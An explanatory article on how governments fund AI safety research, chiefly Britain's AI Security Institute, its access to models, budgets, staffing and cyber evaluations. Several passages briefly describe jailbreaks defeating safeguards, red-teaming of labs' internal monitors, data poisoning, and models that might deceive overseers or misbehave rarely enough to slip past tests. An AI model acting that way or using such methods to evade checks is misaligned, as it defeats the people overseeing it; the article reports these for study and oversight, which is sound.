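# Publicly funded AI safety research: how governments organise it and what limits it

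## What public AI safety research is and what it needs

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. People may misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks, or the system may act in ways its makers did not intend. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this research. Universities and nonprofit groups do some of it, and since 2023 several governments have set up their own bodies for it. Public AI safety research is the part that governments pay for, whether it is done by their own staff or by outside researchers on grants.

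There are two basic arguments for spending public money on AI safety research. The first is that a company testing its own product has a stake in the result. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team the British government set up that year, wrote in its first progress report that without a neutral third party "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". The second is that the research is a public good. A reliable test for a dangerous capability, or the discovery that a common safeguard fails, helps every developer and government, but whoever pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, so private funders alone will pay for too little of it. Companies have run into this funding problem too. When Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, it conceded in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026),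 that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better.

### Three kinds of work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *Our Research Agenda* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the successor to the Taskforce, tests whether models can carry out cyber-attacks. Researchers first work with the security agencies to identify which attacks would do serious damage and what skills an attacker would need. They turn those skills into tasks of rising difficulty, up to professional level, and run automated tests of the model on them. AISI had built more than 80 such tests when it wrote the agenda. Automated tests often underestimate what a model can do,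 so teams of AI and cyber specialists also work with the model manually to find the least human help it needs to complete a task.

More recently, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as frontier closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap is roughly how long a government has to prepare between a company first selling a capability under its own controls and anyone being able to run it without them.

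The second kind of work concerns safeguards, the technical measures that keep a capable model from doing harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a classifier (a second, smaller model that screens inputs and outputs), or remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers attack these measures, report the failures and try to build better ones. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of data filtering on open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen data. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot recall them.

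Alignment researchers try to make models reliably do what people intend, even when the models are more capable than the people checking them. AISI's agenda starts with honesty, because a deceptive system could hide information its overseers need. One method it studies is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A serious known obstacle is the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. AISI's researchers are looking for conditions under which the honest side can still win. They want to prove that if training has converged, meaning that it has settled into a stable result, then a stated claim about the system must hold. Experiments are needed to test whether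 training on real models does converge and whether human judges behave as the theory assumes.

### What the work needs

A theorist who studies AI debate can make considerable progress with little more than a salary. A team that tests unreleased models also needs compute, skilled people, access to the models, and some authority, and a shortage of any one limits what it can do with the others.

Compute is the computing power that researchers use to train, run and test models. Testing takes much less compute than training a frontier model, but an AI agent may still work on a single task for hours, and evaluators have to repeat the task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Fine-tuning a model to bring out hidden abilities takes more compute than testing, and so does interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings. The Frontier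 AI Taskforce made it a core goal to give government researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI.

Qualified people are scarce too. The cyber tests need machine-learning engineers who can get the best performance out of a model and security specialists who can tell whether its output would work, and tests in biology or crime need other experts. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier safety sits inside the companies that build the models, so public bodies have to recruit largely from the firms they examine. The AI Security Institute has argued, however, that state-backed evaluators are uniquely placed to bring national-security knowledge into their tests.

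Access is whatever a developer lets an outsider use or see. A public body with no legal power to demand access depends on the developer's consent, so access is partly a question of authority.

A safety research body can have the authority to demand a model, order a change or stop a release. AISI has a weaker form of authority, which lets it count on ministers and company safety teams to read its findings. The UK government says these findings feed into day-to-day dealings with AI companies and national-security partners. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it also cannot compel companies to share their models. According to press reports summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic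 could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days, and it had no power under British law to shorten the wait.

### Levels of access

Researchers grade access by how far it lets them see into a model, using labels from software testing such as "black-box". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied these labels to outside audits of AI, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divided them into finer levels.

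The lowest level of access is public use of a released model. It shows researchers how the product behaves for ordinary customers, with safeguards in place. It does not show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request lacks the capability or is only held back by its safeguards, and usage limits may prevent researchers from running enough tests for a sound result. The public also already has access to the model by the time researchers find any danger.

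Black-box access before release lets a researcher question the model and read its answers, but not see inside it. A company can make this testing much more informative by supplying a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, switching off the classifiers, or showing the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The researcher can then estimate the most the model could do for a determined attacker, and how much the safeguards reduce that. Testing a sample of answers can still miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. AISI's agenda includes the concern that a model might deliberately misbehave so rarely that a limited test would probably miss it.

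Grey-box access lets a researcher see some of a model's internals, which may include the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researcher can multiply those probabilities along a particular answer to calculate how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning on the researcher's own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden and so gives a firmer upper limit on what the model can do.

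White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Testers can use gradients to guide a search for failures, whereas black-box testers have to guess. Activations can also support conclusions that the model's outputs alone cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. Finding that the model's internal state contains no information about whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence, because the model cannot tailor its answer to information it does not represent. But methods for reading internal states are still imperfect, so failing to find this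 information does not prove that it is absent.

The last level is access to training records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. These records include the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. With them, a researcher can trace a fault to its cause, judge from the data what a model has probably learned, and check whether a company's published results match its internal ones. Audits of widely used public datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Questioning a finished model could not have established that this material was there. Among the earlier levels, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains, white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Access to training records is separate, so a researcher may hold a model's full weights and know nothing about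 its data, or the reverse.

These labels are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as outside-the-box access, so a claim of "deep access" means little without a list of what the developer provided. The length of access also matters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who argue that evaluators with so little time can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

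Companies have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Companies can manage much of the risk by having outsiders run tests on company premises or through an interface on company servers, so that the weights never leave. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* described access beyond the black box as "highly limited" at the start of 2026. Anthropic has since gone further with some private evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Evaluators with such access can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and question staff.

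### Five ways to organise it

Governments have used or considered five main ways to organise publicly funded AI safety research. These differ in who appoints the head, who sets the budget and who can block the publication of findings.

A start-up unit is a team inside a ministry that has its own leadership, hires faster and pays technical staff more. Britain's AISI is the best-known example. Ministers choose a start-up unit's head, and the ministry funds the unit under the finance ministry's usual controls. Because the unit is legally part of the ministry, ministers can withhold its reports.

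An AI safety centre in a standards agency, such as the one in the US Commerce Department, works alongside scientists who develop measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The parent department's leaders choose the centre's head and can delay its publications. The legislature sets the agency's budget, and the agency usually decides the centre's share.

A team in a regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, does research to support a law that the regulator enforces. The regulator appoints the team's head, funds the team from a budget that legislators approve, and decides what to publish, subject to its legal duty to protect companies' trade secrets.

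An arm's-length funder, such as UK Research and Innovation, chooses and pays for research by others without day-to-day direction from ministers. Ministers normally appoint its head and set its total budget, but the researchers it funds generally decide for themselves what to publish, subject to the terms of the grant.

A large public laboratory for AI safety would bring hundreds of researchers and a supercomputer together in one institution. It remains a proposal, and its advocates often take CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as their model. CERN's member states appoint its director-general and set its budget through a council. Its founding treaty requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, but a laboratory working on dangerous capabilities could hardly adopt that rule unchanged.

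## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce: a start-up unit inside a ministry

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD that April to join. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the government brought in that June to build a research team, gave these figures in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report.

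The department was four months old, and earlier policy had given ministers little reason to hire such people. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy by 2022. Existing regulators would deal with uses of AI in their own fields, and nobody would regulate how companies built it. ChatGPT's release late that year raised fears that this approach was not enough.

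### From adopting AI to testing it

In April 2023 ministers committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They mainly wanted it to spread the technology. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* lists infrastructure and public-service procurement as the uses of the money, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Safety was also a priority, but largely to earn the trust needed for wider use.

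Seven weeks later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) described the same £100 million as funding for AI safety and said it was more than any other government had dedicated to the subject. By September the unit had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a mission to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, acknowledged this change of emphasis when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked about it that November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

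In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Prime Minister promised to keep investing for the rest of the decade (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Parliament heard two different figures for this funding. Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, told MPs on 8 November that the £100 million covered two financial years and that funding would continue at that level until 2030 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Three weeks later, Camrose told the Lords that the budget was about £65 million a year, or £400 million in total, as long as AISI kept showing its value. Most of it would go on people, and the rest on compute and secure premises.

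Mian's figure works out at £50 million a year. At the same hearing, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, mentioned that OpenAI was rumoured to have spent $60 million on training GPT-4 alone, which was close to £50 million at the exchange rate of the time. In September, Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that investors had put about $20 billion into companies trying to build super-intelligent AI, up from $20 million a decade earlier (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

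### A chair from industry and a director from Downing Street

Ministers modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the new body "the same agility and delegated authority", so that its chair could make decisions quickly. But AI companies had much less to gain from letting officials test their products than vaccine makers had from Britain's orders, and the AI taskforce had no power to require the tests.

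Hogarth knew the AI industry and its researchers. He had founded a start-up and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He took the job unpaid and reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, which gave the very small team unusually direct access to the top of government. The director, Ollie Ilott, was an experienced civil servant. He came from Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

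The advisory board brought together AI researchers and security officials. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. They sat alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. Clifford told MPs that the security side mattered because private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately.

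To get researchers quickly, the Taskforce accepted people who would not leave their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. Outside organisations supplied expertise that the Taskforce did not yet have. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on catastrophic risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber-attacks. The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by the following February.

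Under this arrangement, the Taskforce had results in time for the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian told MPs that much of this work had not yet been peer reviewed.

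### The rules that stayed the same

The Taskforce described itself as a start-up, but wrote in September that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of the department, whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. The Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior official, was its accounting officer and so answered personally to Parliament for how it spent public money. Its spending went into the department's annual accounts and needed the same Treasury approvals as any other departmental spending. Its appointees were subject to the department's usual conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on taking outside jobs when they left.

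It is hard to say what "delegated authority" meant in practice, because neither the announcement of Hogarth's appointment nor the unit's progress reports mention a rule that ministers waived or a spending limit that they raised. The unit's speed seems to have come from the Prime Minister's backing, Ilott's experience, and part-time and borrowed staff. Normal government procedures still caused problems. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth referred to "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without describing them. A unit that relies on political support instead of formal exemptions may also slow down when a new Prime Minister has other priorities.

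Ministers replaced the AI Council, an expert body that had helped to shape policy, with a pool of experts they could consult when needed. They disbanded the council once its members' terms ended. Camrose told the Lords that the problem was its quarterly meetings, because officials were always preparing for the next one or responding to the last.

Conflicts of interest were a harder problem, because the people best qualified to test AI companies often had money or careers invested in them. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, told MPs that she had gone through every line of his portfolio with him. He would sell at the value on the date of his appointment, so that he could not profit from anything he learned in the job. The department also set up a dedicated team to check other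 recruits quickly, but it did not plan to publish any special declaration of the leaders' interests. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, an MP asked whether Parliament had to take her word for it, and Munby replied that this was how the government's process usually worked. Outsiders therefore had little information for judging conflicts of interest in a unit that recruited so heavily from the industry it examined, though the usual process may be enough for most civil servants.

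Parliament also depended on ministers for news of the unit's findings. Camrose said in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) that AISI reported to the Secretary of State, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". AISI would publish its findings where appropriate, after considering companies' proprietary information and national security.

### The "same resources" goal

The Frontier AI Taskforce aimed to give its researchers "the same resources to work on AI Safety" as their counterparts in industry. This goal covered only safety work, so the government did not have to match the frontier laboratories overall or train a frontier model of its own. The Taskforce did not specify how many chips or researchers, or what level of model access, would count as "the same". In practice, the goal had three parts: model access, compute and people.

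The Taskforce said that the companies had committed to "deep model access", so that its researchers would not be constrained in their evaluations. Clifford described more modest access to MPs in November, saying that the government was not asking for model weights at that stage because it needed only the access that the public would have. He said testers should be able to use a model as a chatbot if the company planned to offer it as one, and to fine-tune or download it if customers could. The agreements also provided for "logging-free" access, so that companies would not use the testers' questions in future versions of the model.

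Clifford's rule makes sense for finding out what a malicious customer could do with a product, but it gives government researchers less access than the company's own safety researchers, who can study a model's weights and activations. One of the Taskforce's stated reasons for wanting compute was interpretability research, which needs that access. Even if the companies had kept every promise on these terms, the Taskforce could have done such research only on open-weight models, which were not usually the most capable ones.

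The Taskforce promised its researchers the computing infrastructure they needed "to hit the ground running" and worked with Downing Street's data science team to supply it. In its second progress report, it acknowledged a "compute divide" between industry and public researchers and looked to Isambard-AI, a planned public supercomputer in Bristol, to narrow it. Donelan told MPs in December 2023 that the machine would start work in summer 2024, so it could not help during the unit's first year.

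The Taskforce promised to hire at "start-up speed", and in September 2023 it planned to expand its team by another order of magnitude. It admitted in October that it could not match company pay, and that researchers also valued the prestige of the leading companies and the chance to learn there. Some senior researchers still joined. Jade Leung came from OpenAI that autumn. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, followed in early 2024, although a potential recruit had told Hogarth in July 2023 that the unit might never get someone like him. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the unit's third progress report, counted 23 technical researchers and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May the unit had more than 30.

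### Measuring progress in years of experience

The Taskforce tracked its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI, a total Hogarth called its "core KPI" (key performance indicator). The total was 3 years when Hogarth arrived, 50 after 11 weeks, 150 after 18 weeks and 168 by January 2024.

This was a reasonable measure for the first few months. The government's most obvious weakness was that it employed almost nobody who had worked on advanced models, and the total showed that this was changing fast. Ministers could easily understand the measure, and a rise from 3 to 150 was too large to be explained by errors in counting.

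It was much less useful as a measure of what the unit could do. One researcher with ten years' experience adds as much as ten researchers with one year each, although ten people can run far more tests. The progress reports do not define frontier experience or explain how part-time staff were counted. The measure leaves out expertise in security or biology, which evaluations also need, and does not show whether the team had access to unreleased models or produced sound results. The total also rises without any hiring, because a team of 23 people gains 23 years of experience every year by staying in post, or nearly six a quarter. That could account for a noticeable part of the 18-year increase between November and January.

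The team also grew more slowly that winter because Krueger returned to academia and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the unit had announced as a research director in October, stepped back from the role. In the fourth progress report, published in May 2024, Hogarth no longer gave the team's total years of experience. He reported the number of researchers and listed what they had produced, including test results for models already on the market. The researchers had found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models.

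### What the companies promised on access, and what they delivered

On 12 June 2023, Sunak announced the first promise, which was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access suggests access before release, but priority access could mean little more than preferential use of an existing product. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

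The promise became more specific at Bletchley Park, where nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford thought this was needed because competition had increased. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, but each month of testing the next model would be a month without sales. He told MPs that the agreement was not binding, and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". Almost five months after Sunak's speech, the government was still negotiating detailed access agreements with the original three companies. Clifford said these were very complex because they had to cover commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

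In December Donelan told MPs that the unit had tested only older models so far, because the next generation was not ready. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun. By then, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a risk. AISI already had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra, but no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in testing.

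In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had partnered with the Taskforce, wrote in its newsletter that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without pre-release testing by AISI. AISI's fourth progress report the next month was more positive, describing "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. But it mentioned only one completed pre-deployment test, on a frontier model it did not name.

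It is hard to tell from this whether any company broke a promise. The June promise could be read as covering released models, and the November one applied to a "next generation" that each company might define differently. Clifford told MPs that he could not give much detail about the access agreements. Claude 3 is the strongest example of a missed test, because Anthropic had made both promises and released the model four months after the summit.

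The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, praised AISI's team but warned that the reported lack of access, if true, would undermine AISI's mission. The MPs on the committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, say whether developers had made any changes as a result, and name any company that had refused access, along with the company's reasons. A general election was imminent, so the committee addressed its recommendations to whoever won.

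Access later improved but remained voluntary. Narayan, a minister, told Parliament in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, a count that includes tests after release. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release while sharing it with similar American organisations (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

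## Britain's AI Security Institute: what the unit became

AISI owed much of its early speed to Rishi Sunak, who lost office in July 2024. It has since worked under Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham, so it is the best available test of whether a start-up unit can outlast the politician who created it. Its legal position has not changed, as it is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It also still describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government".

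### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Performance report*, the new name reflected a focus on protecting national security from the risks of AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, talked about people who would use the technology against Britain. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, announced a team to study criminal misuse and closer work with the security agencies, but insisted that the focus had been on security "from the start", as Sims reported in the trade magazine *Security Matters*.

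Hogarth was largely right about the testing. AISI's first published round of evaluations, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, autonomous agents and safeguards. But the unit had once taken a wider view of harm, which included class bias, the subject of a demonstration it gave at Bletchley Park. Since the renaming, none of the posts listed in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* has had discrimination as its stated subject.

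Other social research continued under the new name. AISI has studied what chatbots tell voters, whether they identify themselves as AI when asked, and how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work. Its alignment research also continued, although a model acting against its makers' intentions is not a security threat in the usual sense of a hostile person or state. The clearest additions after the renaming were work on fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation.

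The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, criticised the defence partnership in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, and argued that these models were themselves a threat to national security because of their cyber vulnerabilities. AISI's research gives some support to the point about vulnerabilities, since its testers keep finding ways around the models' safeguards. It is less clear that the partnership made AISI a promoter of military AI, because a defence ministry that plans to use these models also needs someone to test them.

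### A change of leaders

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, was running AISI by December 2025 and was still its interim director the following May. By November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Hogarth has remained chair throughout.

Jade Leung's departure from full-time work probably mattered more. Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer since 2024 and was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so the person who oversaw the technical work could report its findings directly to Downing Street. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would leave both posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists Leung's new roles as vice-chair of AISI, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (a different body from the 2023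 one) and part-time visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser to the Prime Minister.

The announcement came in the same week as the first reports that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI. Nothing connects the two events, but AISI was losing its most senior technical manager just when it needed influence with the companies and in Washington. Small units with direct access to ministers tend to be vulnerable to such departures, because the access often belongs to a person rather than the institution.

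### Money and staff

In mid-2026, AISI reported its funding as £66 million per financial year, nearly the same as the £65 million a year that Viscount Camrose described to the Lords in 2023. The budget had therefore kept to the original plan through two changes of Prime Minister, though inflation had reduced what it could buy.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a much larger figure, £360 million, but not the period it covers. It is almost certainly a total over several years, since it would pay for about five and a half years at £66 million a year. The newspaper compared it with the roughly $10 million the US centre would receive in 2026 alone. At the newspaper's exchange rate, AISI had about $88 million a year, still nearly nine times as much.

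On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million" for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. It is unclear which years this covers, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no dates for the AISI money, although it gives an annual amount for research on AI and jobs. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, or by a little more than a third if spread over five. The Prime Minister's Office later said the Budget included a total of £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That total probably includes the £120 million.

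Counts of staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) differ mainly because they cover different groups. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. AISI said in October that it had over 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, and it lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The newspaper's figure therefore looks like a count of technical staff only. A figure of about 250 has also circulated. It would be plausible as a total for all staff, but AISI's website gives no overall figure to check it against.

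### Testing Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and decided not to release it to the public, because the company feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The New York Times. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

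AISI used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a security weakness to reach a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a harder test, in which an AI agent works alone through a long series of steps on a simulated network, as a real intruder would. One of AISI's ranges imitates a company's network. The full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

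Long attacks are a demanding test because mistakes accumulate. If a model completed each step 95 per cent of the time and could not retry, it would get through all 32 steps in about one attempt in five. Real agents can try again, so their success also depends on whether they detect their errors and recover from them.

AISI found that Mythos continued the steady improvement of earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges and improved significantly on the multi-step attacks. Within weeks it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations, so Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos had not kept this level of ability inside one company for long. The New York Times reported that models from both companies could carry out the 32-step attack much faster than a human expert.

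These results also changed AISI's view of how fast the field was advancing. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the technology news site DIGIT. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models were ahead of even the faster trend.

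A simulated network can still give a misleading picture of the danger. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut systems down, and its network may be laid out in ways the model has not encountered. The comparison between models is more reliable than any prediction about a particular target, because each model is tested on the same network. Ministers also needed this comparison most, because it showed that something had changed within months.

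### Persuasion and open models

AISI's best-known work outside security is a study of how AI models persuade people, published in the journal *Science* on 4 December 2025. In large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive, the researchers found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, though these shifts may not last until an election or change how people vote. Two years before the study appeared, a senior official had admitted to MPs that much of the unit's first work had not been peer reviewed, so publication in a leading journal was an advance in its scientific standing.

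AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks is more directly useful to government. AISI takes an open model, finds the closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. By this estimate, open models with abilities similar to Mythos would appear between August and November 2026. Officials could use such a date to decide how quickly hospitals or power companies should fix their systems.

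The method counts from a model's release, so it leaves out the time a company has the model in-house before launch. The best unreleased models therefore have a longer lead than the estimate. The gap also varies from one open model to another. In July 2026 AISI and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

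### What companies did with the findings

AISI's red team simulates attacks on models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, then sends the results to the developers. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back, and that "they actually strengthen their system with us". The team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

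These accounts are good evidence that AISI helps companies fix particular faults. They are weaker evidence that models are becoming hard to misuse, because AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. They also include no case in which a company delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings. In 2024, MPs asked the government whether developers had changed anything as a result of the tests. The public answer is still mostly that developers fixed the faults AISI showed them.

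AISI's access has deepened in some respects. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier laboratories' internal monitors, systems that ordinary customers never see and that companies use to catch misbehaviour by their own AI agents. It has also signed research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has worked with Anthropic on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data.

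Some of AISI's influence does not depend on the companies' permission. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year.

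### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and the government published it that afternoon. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

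The directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They had no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

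Burnham told the committee that humans must stay in control of the technology and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He set out four principles that he wanted other countries to discuss during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
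- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other governments.

Research teams rarely have a letter read out by the Prime Minister within a day, but this one probably did not change the government's direction by itself. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told MPs that his statement also drew on conversations with company leaders and other governments. AISI put its technical authority behind a warning that ministers were ready to give. Ministers chose to publish this letter and could have kept a less convenient one private.

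### When the test subjects attacked real people

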